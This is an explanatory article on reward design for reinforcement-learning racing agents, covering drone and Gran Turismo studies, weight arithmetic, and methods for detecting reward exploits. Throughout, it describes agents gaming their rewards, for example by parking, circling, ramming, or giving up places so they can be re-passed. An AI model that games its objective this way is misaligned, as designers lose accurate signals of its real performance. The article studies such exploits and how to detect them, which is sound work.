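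| Track | Dense: lap time | Dense: runs completed | Sparse: lap time | Sparse: runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Figure of eight, obstacles | – | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Complex | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
| Complex, obstacles | – | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

The dense reward produced laps 10 to 12 percent shorter on open tracks, but the drones trained on it never completed a lap among obstacles. Pasumarti and colleagues blame the progress term, which penalizes a drone for moving away from the gate.

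The cancelling sum for progress rewards suggests a narrower explanation, more likely to do with exploration. A drone loses 1 point for each metre it flies away from the gate and regains it by flying that metre back, so apart from discounting, a successful detour doesn't reduce its total reward. But a drone that has not yet found the way round an obstacle receives only the loss. Measuring progress along a path round the obstacle would help. A road's centreline already provides such a path for a car in a bend, so the result is weak evidence against centreline progress in car racing. Pasumarti and colleagues point out that a path planned in advance would not cope with moving obstacles.

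In the next test, drones from all four set-ups raced each other in pairs, 50 times on each version of each track. The drones trained with a rival on the sparse reward won 91.17 percent of their races on average, including those on the tracks with obstacles, where their dense opponents had failed to complete a lap when flying alone. On the open figure of eight, they won all 50 races against the dense drone trained alone, but only 62 percent against the sparse drone trained alone and 66 percent against the dense drone trained with a rival. On the open complex track, they won 84 percent against the dense drone trained alone.

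Training with an opponent and adding the overtaking term to the dense reward did not help. Drones trained this way often lost more races than those trained alone with the dense reward, and they still failed among obstacles. The researchers suspect that the two dense terms were hard to balance. Training with an opponent did help when the reward was sparse. The two sparse set-ups differed only in the number of drones, but only the drones trained together raced successfully among the obstacles on the complex track.

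Win rates were lower against two of the opponents because other drones often hit the winning drone or behaved erratically in ways it had not met in training. The same weakness appeared with real drones on the figure of eight, where each pair raced three times. The dense drone that had trained with a rival flew badly and lost to every other opponent, but all three of its races against the proposed method ended in draws. The proposed method's drone crashed twice while it had a clear lead and once as both drones rushed for the central gate. Three races are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a policy that beats good opponents can fail to win against a poor one.

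On the complex track, the drones also slowed down once a rival had crashed, from an average of 5.9 m/s to 5.3 m/s. This is consistent with the reward, which then gives 10 points for each remaining gate and 50 for each lap, regardless of speed. A designer who wants the fastest possible lap as well as the win would have to reward speed separately.

Another learned tactic is harder to classify. In a real race, a drone with a slight lead swung wide as it entered a gate, forcing its rival to the outside and into the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues count this as successful blocking, but a steward in a car race might call it pushing a rival off the road. The reward has no term for fair racing, and eliminating a rival can be worth up to 80 points a lap to the drone that was behind. The formula could therefore also reward deliberate ramming when the attacker is likely to survive, though the researchers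 do not report any.

### Racing against a league

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept a dense reward and concentrated on the opponents. Their drones race in groups of four around a 75 m track with seven gates. At each step, the reward combines four terms:

| Term | Weight | Size per step |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the next gate | 1.0 | About 0.3 at 15 m/s |
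| Rotation penalty | 0.005 | 0.005 × rotation rate |
| Rank | 0.01 | 0.01 in first place, 0.0025 in fourth |
| Proximity penalty | 0.01 | See below |

The proximity penalty applies when the nearest rival is less than 20 cm away:

penalty = (0.01 × v + 1) × e^(−7x)

where v is the drone's speed and x falls from 1 at 20 cm to 0 at 10 cm, where the simulator registers a collision. At 15 m/s, the penalty is 0.001 at the edge of the zone, 0.03 at 15 cm and 1.15 at the point of contact. A collision between drones brings a final penalty that also grows with speed, and in nine cases out of ten it ends the run.

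The rank reward is tiny compared with what a drone earns by flying steadily. The discount factor is 0.985 at 50 decisions a second, which gives an effective horizon of about 1.3 seconds. Over that time, steady flight at 15 m/s earns about 20 points, while moving from fourth place to first adds only 0.5. By this rough calculation, a drone should accept a crash risk of no more than about 2 percent for rank alone, compared with 71 percent in the sparse-reward example.

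Geles and colleagues compared five ways of training:

- alone, with no information about opponents
- four agents learning together, each with its own network
- self-play against earlier copies of the same agent
- league play
- league play with a simpler network for handling information about opponents

In league play, the learning agent races earlier copies of itself 75 percent of the time, with recent copies more likely to appear. Otherwise, its opponents come from a fixed pool of 20 drones, four trained alone and 16 taken from different stages of training a group together. At the start of training, the agent cannot see or hit its opponents, so it learns to fly fast before collisions can lead it to fly cautiously.

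The largest test had 64,000 simulated four-drone races. The researchers took four saved policies from each method, drew 1,000 combinations of opponents and ran each combination from 64 starting arrangements.

| Training | Average lap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Most first places, but failed to finish most races |
| Together | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes than alone, still fragile |
| Self-play | 5.06 s | Completed about 80% of the race distance |
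| League play | 4.96 s | Highest completion, rarely last |

League play was only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the fastest method. The version with the simpler network hit gates more often than opponents. Its failures came from how the network received information about rivals, not from the reward, so changing the reward weights would have been the wrong fix.

A separate test raced each policy against copies of itself, in groups of up to eight. Averaged over all group sizes, 23.30 percent of the league-trained drones crashed, compared with 77.99 percent of those trained alone. This gap is partly due to the test's design, because identical drones that ignore each other choose the same line. In four-drone races, they had an 85 percent chance of colliding at the first gate. Self-play, a fairer comparison, matched league play at about 90 percent completion with four drones, the number used in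 training, but fell behind as more joined. League play still had a 56 percent completion rate with eight drones.

The agents that had learned together did well in training but had not learned a general way to avoid collisions. They hardly ever collided with their usual partners, because each had settled on a different line through the gates. When the researchers raced each agent against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60 percent. Sony AI's experiment with different groups of training opponents also suggests that good training results can mislead.

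Geles and colleagues also varied the proximity weight and, for each value, raced four league-trained policies against their own copies. Higher weights made flight safer but slower. They chose 0.01, at which the drones kept competitive lap times and completed over 89 percent of the race.

The sweep is useful because it shows the trade-off across weights instead of reporting only the chosen one. However, it does not isolate the proximity penalty, because the same weight also scales the speed-dependent part of the final penalty for hitting another drone. Setting the weight to zero does not remove the proximity penalty either, since the formula still leaves a penalty of up to 1 point at every speed. The results also come from one track, with copies as the only opponents, so a designer can reuse the method more safely than the chosen weight.

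The league-trained policy flew real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. It finished all five one-on-one races, while Schaepper completed 53 percent of the distance on average. In four races with three autonomous drones, the autonomous drones averaged 92 percent of the distance and Schaepper 58 percent. Schaepper had finished every solo trial, and said that falling behind early forces a pilot to take riskier lines. The autonomous drones kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind.

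Geles and colleagues credit this steadiness to training with other agents. The reward could also explain it, since a drone gains so little from a better rank that it has no reason to take more risks when it is behind. Training an agent in the same league with a much larger rank weight would help separate the two explanations, but the study does not include such an agent.

### Where the two drone studies disagree

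Pasumarti and colleagues conclude that dense progress rewards are unnecessary and can do harm, but Geles and colleagues obtained fast and comparatively safe racing with progress as the largest reward term. The studies also differ on drones trained alone on a dense reward. Geles and colleagues found that such drones took the largest share of first places. In Pasumarti and colleagues' simulations, the proposed method beat such drones in 92 of 100 races on the open tracks. With real drones on the figure of eight, however, the two methods had the same average win rate against all opponents.

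| | Pasumarti and colleagues | Geles and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drones per race | 2 | 4, with tests of up to 8 |
| Main reward | Leading at gates and laps | Progress towards the next gate |
| Training opponents | One rival learning at the same time | Earlier copies and a fixed pool |
| Tracks | Two small ones, with and without obstacles | One larger one, without obstacles |
| Main measure | Races won | Share of the race completed |

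Differences between the tracks explain part of the disagreement. Both studies measure progress as the reduction in distance to the next gate, which works when nothing blocks the way. The dense reward failed most seriously among obstacles, which Geles and colleagues did not use, so their results cannot refute that finding.

In the two-drone study, the drones trained with a dense reward that included an overtaking term performed badly. This may be due as much to their opponents as to the reward, because they had trained with a single partner. Geles and colleagues found that training with fixed partners produces fragile policies even when the reward is dense and includes a proximity penalty. The same fragility could explain why the drones trained with the sparse reward crashed against unfamiliar rivals.

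Which drone is better also depends on how races are scored. Suppose one drone wins 40 percent of its races and crashes in the rest, while another wins 30 percent, comes second in 60 percent and crashes in 10 percent. If only wins count, the first drone is better. With 10 points for a win and 8 for second place, as in Sophy's races, the first drone averages 4 points and the other 7.8. Geles and colleagues accept that drones trained alone may be the better choice when only first place matters.

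Neither study tested the other's method. A direct comparison would train drones with each reward, once against a single partner and once in a league, and race them all on the same tracks with and without obstacles. Until then, the evidence for varying the training opponents is stronger than the evidence for either reward, because policies in both studies failed against rivals that behaved differently from their training partners, even though one study used a sparse reward and the other a dense one.

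## Setting the weights

Weights determine how much of one reward term offsets another. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and a collision loses 250, an agent gains by colliding whenever the contact is worth more than 250 m of progress. Designers often set weights by training an agent, watching it race and adjusting them. Gran Turismo Sophy's developers told *Nature*'s referees that they had chosen many settings by manual trial and error or limited sweeps. They said they had studied variations of the rewards and the agent's inputs most thoroughly, and claimed only that the final values were "sufficiently good".

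Setting the weights by trial and error is slow. Each Sophy experiment occupied 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days. In 2025, Ma and colleagues reported that training a production-level Sophy agent took about ten days on one data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4s. Sophy's reward had seven terms on each track. If the progress weight is fixed at 1, six weights remain, and testing five values of each takes 30 experiments if the designer changes one weight at a time or 15,625 to try every combination. The designer can rule out many of those values beforehand with some arithmetic.

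### Putting the terms in common units

The size of a weight says little about how strongly it acts, because reward terms have different units. Suppose the toy car drives straight across the 40 m infield of the hairpin at 40 m/s, and the designer wants this to cost 200 points. The right weight depends on what the off-course term counts:

| Off-course term counts | Size for this cut | Weight needed |
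|---|---|---|
| Decisions off course | 10 | 20 |
| Metres off course | 40 | 5 |
| Seconds × (km/h)² | 20,736 | 0.0096 |

All three weights give this cut the same penalty. Expressing the penalty for a typical event in metres of progress makes the terms easier to compare.

The collision penalty also has to account for how long contact typically lasts. At ten decisions per second, a penalty of 50 points per decision adds up to 50 for a tap that lasts one decision, 250 for a half-second contact, and 1,000 for a two-second push. A designer can measure how long contacts last in the simulator before training to judge whether 50 points per decision is sensible.

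### Finding weights for the toy race

Suppose the toy reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, on or off the track, and subtracts x points per metre driven off the track and y points per collision. Each pair of these three terms allows at least one bad tradeoff.

Cutting the hairpin saves 3 seconds, worth 120 points. In traffic it also avoids, say, a 10 percent chance of a collision, so the gain rises to 120 + 0.1y, where y is the number of points lost in a collision. As before, pushing a rival aside gains 50 points, and slowing down near other cars loses 20 points but lowers the chance of a collision from 10 to 5 percent.

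Off-course and collision charges also compete with each other. If a rival moves across, the toy car can avoid it by driving over 30 m of grass, or it can stay on the road and hit it. Leaving out discounting and any time lost in these manoeuvres, the conditions for good behaviour are:

| Terms | Exploit | Condition that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, off-course | Cutting the hairpin | 40x > 120 + 0.1y |
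| Progress, collision | Pushing a rival aside | y > 50 |
| Progress, collision | Slowing down near every car | 0.05y < 20, so y < 400 |
| Off-course, collision | Hitting a rival to stay on the road | y > 30x |

With x = 5, the collision penalty must be between 150 and 400. A penalty of 250 leaves a similar margin on both sides, because it is about 1.7 times the lower limit and the upper limit is 1.6 times 250. Cutting the hairpin then loses 200 points and gains 145.

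Now suppose the agent still cuts a corner occasionally, and the designer triples the off-course charge to be safe. Driving over the grass to avoid a rival now costs 450 points and hitting the rival costs 250, so the agent hits it. Doubling the collision charge fixes that and makes the agent timid:

| Off-course charge, x | Collision charge, y | What the agent gains by doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | Cutting the hairpin |
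| 5 | 250 | None of the four exploits |
| 15 | 250 | Hitting a rival to stay on the road |
| 15 | 500 | Slowing down near every car |

If x exceeds about 13.3, no collision penalty meets all four conditions. The designer then has to lower x or change one of the terms, for example by reducing the penalty for leaving the track at low speed.

The margin matters because the inputs are estimates. If slowing down lowers the chance of a collision by 8 percentage points instead of 5, the upper limit for y falls from 400 to 250, the chosen value. A designer should therefore measure collision rates and time losses with an early agent, then redo the calculation.

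### Weights in Gran Turismo rewards

Wurman and colleagues gave Sophy a separate set of weights for each of its three tracks. The cars differed too, and so did some of the terms:

| | Seaside | Lago Maggiore | Sarthe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Fast road car | GT3-class race car | Red Bull X2019, over 300 km/h |
| Off-course charge | Time × speed² | Time × speed² | Time × speed, doubled in two chicanes |
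| Tyre-slip charge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unsporting-collision charge | No | No | Yes |
| Passing bonus | Whole track | Whole track | Off in the same two chicanes |

The off-course weight for Sarthe is therefore not comparable with the other two. One second off the track at 288 km/h counts as 288 units at Sarthe and 82,944 under the squared formula, so the Sarthe weight would have to be 288 times as large to give the same penalty at that speed.

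The later *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* gives a single set of weights for three different combinations of car and track, from a front-wheel-drive Audi on the narrow Tokyo track to a car that reaches 340 km/h at Sarthe. The table compares these weights with those of the 2024 time-trial agent and with the default racing weights in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. A dash means the term does not apply or is not part of the comparison.

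| Term | 2024, time trial | 2025, racing | 2026 defaults, racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off-course time × speed | 10 | 10 | – |
| Wall contact time × speed | 10 | 20 | – |
| Steering change | 3 | 0.5 | – |
| Steering history | 5 | 5 | – |
| Contact with a car, fixed | – | 6 | – |
| Speed difference at contact, squared | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ground gained on rivals | – | 3 | 0.5 |

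The last two rows show why a weight is hard to judge alone. If speeds are in metres per second, an agent that hits a car at a speed difference of 10 m/s loses 50 points in both racing rewards. In the 2026 reward, that cancels the overtaking points for 100 m gained on a rival. In the 2025 reward, it cancels the points for less than 17 m, or about 27 m if the contact lasts half a second and the fixed penalty applies at every decision. The same collision weight therefore leaves a much stronger incentive to take risks in the 2025 reward. In the 2026 work, the overtaking and collision weights serve as the controls for aggression, and both are learned instead of set by hand in the experiments on making an agent more aggressive or more timid.

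### How discounting changes the price

All of these trade-offs assume that the gain and loss arrive at the same time. When the loss comes later, discounting makes it count for less. Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896, for example, gives a horizon of only about 9.6 seconds.

Discounting can weaken Gran Turismo's own penalties, because a penalised car serves them later, by slowing to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. Suppose the toy car gains 50 points by pushing a rival, and the resulting penalty loses it 3 seconds, or 120 points, in a zone 20 seconds further on. Without discounting, the push loses 70 points overall. At Sophy's discount factor, the 120 points count as only 15 at the moment of the push, so the car gains 35. Subtracting points for a collision at the moment of contact avoids this delay.

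The next table gives the penalty needed to cancel a 50-point gain under Sophy's discount factor and under 0.98, the factor Fuchs and colleagues used for one of their cars.

| Delay before the penalty | Discount factor 0.98 | Discount factor 0.9896 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| 5 seconds | 137 | 84 |
| 10 seconds | 377 | 142 |
| 20 seconds | 2,843 | 405 |

A designer who changes the discount factor has therefore changed the prices of all delayed consequences, even with the weights untouched.

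The decision rate has a similar effect. Wurman and colleagues tried rates from 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above 10. At 60 decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.9896 would give a horizon of only 1.6 seconds, and keeping the original horizon would require a factor of about 0.9983. Fixed penalties per decision would also add up to six times as much per second, so the penalty for a half-second touch at 6 points per decision would rise from 30 points to 180. The progress reward per second would not increase in this way, because the car covers fewer metres per decision.

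### What ending a run adds to the penalty

If a collision ends the run, the agent incurs the collision penalty and also loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The toy car's expected discounted reward from racing on is about 400 points, so a penalty of 250 becomes a total loss of about 650. That is well above the 400-point threshold above which slowing down near other cars becomes worthwhile. Ending the run already loses the car about 400 points, which leaves no room for a separate penalty.

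In the training code, the difference is a single flag. Sophy's published pseudocode trains two networks to predict future reward and uses the lower of their predictions. Apart from a small term that encourages exploration, the training target has the form

target = reward + discount × (1 − done) × predicted future reward

Setting "done" to 1 removes future rewards from the sum. Sophy's program never does this, even when a training run stops after 150 seconds, so a collision lowers the sum only through the collision penalty and whatever time the car loses.

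When a collision ends the run, the agent also loses the points it would have earned later, and this loss grows as the agent improves. An agent that averages 10 m/s loses about 100 future points, compared with about 400 at 40 m/s. A collision penalty that works early in training can therefore make the same agent too cautious once it has learned to drive.

*SceneFactory* (2026), a simulator for ordinary driving with many cars, shows how much ending a run can add to a collision penalty. A collision subtracts 6 points, ends the car's run and sets its later dense rewards to zero. Progress along the route earns 2 points per metre, so the 6-point penalty alone equals only 3 m of driving, but the car also forfeits the progress points it could have earned on the rest of the route. Leaving aside discounting and any reward for reaching the goal, the total loss is up to about 206 points with 100 m left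 and 8 with 1 m left. These totals are deduced from the formula, and the simulator's designers do not report reckless driving near the goal, though they do say that the weights took extensive iteration.

### The 2,000 points already earned

A designer who miscalculates an incentive can choose the wrong fix. In the training log *TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, choeyunbeom described a car that repeatedly crashed at a curve 2,400 m into a 3,600 m lap, and blamed the crashes on the penalty being only 500 points when the car had earned 2,000 on the way there. The car keeps those 2,000 points whatever it does next, so only the reward from the curve onwards matters.

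If the rest of the lap earns reward at the same rate, it is worth another 1,000 points. The log's program also ended a run with a charge of only 10 points if the car stood almost still for 150 steps. The choices at the curve are then:

| Choice | Already earned | From the curve onwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 2,000 | −500 | 1,500 |
| Stop and wait | 2,000 | −10 | 1,990 |
| Get through and finish | 2,000 | +1,000 | 3,000 |

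Crashing is the worst of the three. The order would be the same whether the first column held 20,000 points or none. Given these figures, lack of skill is the more likely explanation.

The fix replaced the old 500-point penalty with one of 200 points plus a tenth of the distance driven in metres. The new penalty is 440 points at the curve and exceeds the old one only beyond 3,000 m. After the change, the agent got through the curve about 35 percent of the time. The explanation in the log is the new penalty, but a smaller penalty cannot have been a stronger deterrent. More likely causes are the agent's additional practice and the bonuses for driving beyond 2,000 m, which the same change doubled.

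The agent then began to park before difficult sections. It would drive 1,000 to 2,000 m, slow to less than 1 km/h and wait for the run to end. Low speed ended 62 percent of runs. In this case the log compares the right penalties, 10 points for stopping and 440 for crashing at the curve.

The printed reward makes parking even more attractive than that comparison suggests. It pays 0.1 points per metre, so the 1,200 m after the curve are worth only 120 points, leaving bonuses aside. With a chance p of getting through, driving on beats stopping if

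120p − 440(1 − p) > −10

which requires p to be above 77 percent. At 35 percent, the agent should stop. The new penalty also grows by 0.1 points per metre, exactly as fast as the distance reward. An agent that is going to crash therefore ends with −200 points wherever it does so, and gains nothing by getting further first.

To stop the parking, choeyunbeom ended the run as soon as the speed fell below 20 km/h. Low-speed endings fell to 18 percent, and the average speed rose from 45 to 82 km/h. But the penalty for stopping stayed at 10, so stopping before the curve still brought a much smaller penalty than crashing there.

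The code may explain why removing the wait helped. The printed version multiplies the total distance driven by 0.1. If the program did this at every step, a car waiting at 2,400 m would collect 240 points per step, or 36,000 over the 150 steps. This is a guess, because the printed code may be simplified. A log of each reward term's total per run would show whether it is right.

### Compromises that fixed weights cannot reach

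Even with correct weights, a weighted sum cannot select every reasonable driving style. Suppose training can produce three drivers for the toy race. The last three columns give each driver's score, which is progress minus contact penalties, for three penalty sizes.

| Driver | Progress in 60 s | Contacts | Charge 60 | Charge 100 | Charge 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2,000 m | 0 | 2,000 | **2,000** | **2,000** |
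| Balanced | 2,160 m | 2 | 2,040 | 1,960 | 1,880 |
| Fast | 2,400 m | 4 | **2,160** | **2,000** | 1,840 |

The balanced driver never scores highest, because it beats the cautious driver only if the charge is below 80 points per contact and beats the fast one only if the charge is above 120. If a designer raises the charge gradually, the best policy jumps straight from four contacts to none at 100 points.

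No charge makes the balanced driver score highest, because it gives up too much speed for its safety. The midpoint between the two extreme drivers is 2,200 m of progress with two contacts, but the balanced driver covers only 2,160 m. If it covered 2,260 m, it would score highest at any charge between 70 and 130. The problem does not arise in every race. Geles and colleagues found a usable intermediate value for their drones' proximity weight by sweeping it.

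If only averages matter, the designer loses nothing, because tossing a coin before each race to choose between the cautious and the fast driver averages 2,200 m and two contacts, which is better than the balanced driver. That no longer holds if the stewards disqualify anyone with three contacts, since the fast driver would then be disqualified every time it raced, while the balanced driver would always finish legally. The designer could select the balanced driver directly by setting a limit of two contacts.

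Sophy's developers settled such trade-offs by choosing among trained policies as well as by setting weights. They told *Nature*'s referees that training converged to a region around the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot improve on one aim without getting worse on another. Within that region, the agent gained and lost skills as training continued, and the last policy was usually not the best. The team saved thousands of policies and selected those with the best trade-offs between lap time, off-course driving and collisions. After further tests, people chose which of these would race. The driving style the public saw therefore reflects that selection as well as the reward.

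### When a more skilled agent reaches the break-even point

A weight can work for months and then fail because the agent has improved. The standard study of this is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022). Some of its faulty rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, and others measured the wrong thing or covered too little. It varied the agents' ability, for example by changing the size of their networks. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply when the agents became able to do something new.

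In one simulation of cars joining a motorway, the reward used average speed as a proxy for short journeys. More capable agents learned to keep cars from merging, so traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars on the slip road waited. That reward measured the wrong thing, but setting a weight wrongly can cause an equally abrupt failure.

In the toy race, suppose that a successful push gains 100 points, a failed one loses 200 because the car spins, and contact costs 30 either way. If the push succeeds with probability q, its average value is

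100q − 200(1 − q) − 30 = 300q − 230

Pushing breaks even when it succeeds 77 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time loses 20 points per attempt and has no reason to push. At 80 percent, it gains 10 points per attempt and should push at every opportunity, so its racing becomes much dirtier even though its skill and return have changed only slightly.

Testing the 30-point collision penalty on the weaker agent would not have revealed a fault. It is safer to calculate the minimum penalty for an agent that carries out the exploit perfectly, which here gives a value above 100 points. The maximum, at which the agent becomes too cautious, should be calculated for a clumsy agent, because it collides more often and gains more by holding back.

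## Detecting exploits before and after training

Break-even arithmetic only covers exploits the designer has already imagined. A broader test compares the reward with a person's judgement of whole drives, and it can start before any agent is trained. The designer needs some recorded or written-out drives, the return the reward gives each one, and a person's opinion of which are better. Scoring a drive takes seconds, whereas training a Gran Turismo agent to race in traffic takes a week or more.

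### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues turned this idea into a list of checks. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last four is a warning. The racing examples here are new.

| Check | Example of a failure in racing |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of a result? | Points for staying near the centreline |
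| 2. Does it rank some drives differently from people? | Ramming a rival scores above following it |
| 3. Does it accept more risk than people would? | One collision in every five attempts to pass |
| 4. Does it encourage a bad habit that the agent has learned? | Circling to collect targets |
| 5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | Nothing for passing |
| 6. Does it count one outcome twice? | A collision penalty plus a penalty for the damage |
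| 7. Did the designer tune it by watching trained agents? | A new collision weight after every bad race |
| 8. Is the published description incomplete? | No mention of whether a collision ends the run |

They applied the checks to 19 papers on autonomous driving and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten described its reward, discount factor, time step and end conditions in full, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine. At least 13 of the 19 reward functions gave reward for habits such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian.

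All eight teams that explained their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Knox and colleagues object that a reward tuned this way may suit only one learning algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which gives it time to learn exploits that the trial agents never found. Gran Turismo Sophy's hand-tuned reward would also fail a check for trial-and-error tuning, so a reward that fails needs more testing but isn't necessarily flawed.

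### How many crashes a reward accepts

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They assumed anyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash a higher return.

The third check adds a drive that arrives safely. It looks for the probability p of arriving at which the reward is indifferent between setting off and staying parked:

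G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return without discounting. Suppose a 1 km trip earns 10 points on arrival, parking earns 0 and a crash halfway loses 50. The two sides are equal when p is 5/6, or five arrivals for every crash. The car then covers five full trips and half of a sixth for each crash:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length = 5.5 km

Under this reward, any driver who crashes less than once every 5.5 km scores better than a parked car. Knox and colleagues compared this break-even crash rate for nine published rewards with US crash statistics. Even under the strictest, a driver could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car. One of the nine came from a racing game, and they say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it.

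In racing, a useful set of three drives to compare is following a rival, passing it cleanly and hitting it while trying to pass. Following is a better reference point than a parked car, since few people would rather miss a race than retire from it halfway. Suppose a clean pass in the toy race earns 60 points more than following, and a collision earns 250 fewer. If p is the probability of a clean pass, trying to pass and following have the same expected reward when 60p = 250(1 − p), or when p is about 81 percent. An agent maximizing this reward would therefore accept a collision in almost one of every five attempts, a rate that a steward can judge more easily than a weight.

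If the steward would tolerate only one collision in 50 attempts, the collision penalty has to be 49 × 60, or 2,940 points, far above the 400 points at which the toy car starts slowing down near every rival. Knox and colleagues recognise this conflict and suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to the true value as the agent improves. In the toy race, slowing down loses 20 points, so a penalty of 2,940 becomes usable once slowing down lowers the chance of a collision by less than 0.7 percentage points.

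### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Single comparisons can reveal a fault, but they don't measure how well a reward agrees with a person overall. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many comparisons into one number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A trajectory is the record of a drive, step by step. A person picks the better drive in each pair, and a program checks which one has the higher return:

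coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The next table applies it to the toy reward, which gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 5 points per metre off the track and 250 per collision. Each drive lasts a minute, and the returns are undiscounted.

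| Drive the person prefers | Return | Other drive | Return | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the road at the hairpin | 2,400 | Cuts the hairpin | 2,320 | Yes |
| Follows a rival at 39 m/s | 2,340 | Pushes the rival aside | 2,140 | Yes |
| Avoids a rival by crossing 30 m of grass | 2,250 | Hits the rival | 2,150 | Yes |
| Races on after a rival hits it from behind | 2,150 | Waits 5 seconds at the roadside | 2,200 | No |

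There are no ties, so the coefficient is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. The disagreement comes from penalising a driver for someone else's mistake. Lowering the collision penalty to 200 ties the last pair and raises the coefficient to 3 / √(4 × 3), or 0.87. A penalty of 180 raises it to 1 and is still within the 150 to 400 range that prevented the four exploits considered earlier.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided the drives in each pair start from the same situation. Otherwise, shaping adds a different constant to each return and can reverse the pair's order. A longer clip also gives the car more time to collect points, so Ma and colleagues, who use the coefficient to screen rewards for Gran Turismo 7, compare average reward per step.

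In a user study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of rewards for a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with an added chart of the rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the chart added.

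Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time needed to rank the trajectories. The study derived that ranking from the task's own performance measure. In racing, people would have to rank the drives themselves, and their mistakes would affect the coefficient.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft between two flags. All of them saw the returns for 15 pairs of clips and an expert's preferences between the clips, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were tiny and each average has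 a standard error of about 20 percentage points. The work also remained slow, as participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

### Drives nobody thought to include

A coefficient of 1 shows agreement only on the drives in the test. Suppose the designer of the toy reward mistakenly rewards the absolute value of progress. Every return in the table stays the same because none of the cars goes backwards, and with a collision penalty of 180 the coefficient is still 1. But the car can earn full points by driving up and down one straight. Similarly, a test of the CoastRunners score would have needed a clip of a boat circling in the lagoon to reveal the exploit.

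Muslimani and colleagues recommend using drives that differ clearly in style, and they took their own trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated closely with those from 1,200. The grid has only 16 squares, so this is weak evidence that 12 drives would be enough for a track with 20 cars.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a task as complex as driving. It suggests software that generates critical scenarios as a first step towards automating these checks.

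A designer can also write short scripts that make a car do things no sensible driver would, such as staying parked, reversing over the start line, circling on a wide straight, or leaning on a rival for two seconds. Running these scripts in the simulator tests the reward code as well as the formula, so it would catch a mistake such as a car losing a lap's worth of points at the start line. It cannot catch exploits that the designer did not think of or that take more skill than the scripted driving has.

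### Logging each term separately

Once training starts, the total return cannot distinguish better racing from an exploit. Other performance measures are not enough on their own either. If an agent collides often and its return is unknown, nobody can tell whether it failed to optimize its reward or the reward itself encourages driving that leads to collisions. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, eight used shaped rewards, and only three of those eight reported the agent's return.

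A more useful log has a separate line for each reward term and for several outcomes that earn the agent nothing. Suppose the toy reward pays 50 points for each pass and subtracts nothing when a rival passes back. The log for a three-minute race might change like this:

| | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 7,100 | 6,940 |
| Passing | 100 | 500 |
| Collisions | −250 | −250 |
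| **Return** | **6,950** | **7,190** |
| Times overtaken | 1 | 9 |
| Places gained | 1 | 1 |

The return has risen by 3 percent, which looks like ordinary improvement. The separate lines show that the agent has given up progress to make eight more passes, and that rivals have overtaken it eight more times. It is probably letting them through so it can pass them again.

Other exploits leave different signs:

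| Exploit | Signs in the reward terms | Signs in other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Following a fast rival | Return rises, passing reward near zero | Finishing position stays flat |
| Waiting for traffic to clear | Few collision penalties | Many seconds at standstill |
| Circling or shuttling | Progress or target points rise | Few completed laps |
| Cutting a corner | Off-course penalties at the same place each lap | Faster time for that part of the track |
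| Crashing to escape a time penalty | Total time penalty falls | Runs become shorter |
| Ramming that the fault rule misses | Few fault penalties | Long contact time, rivals spinning |
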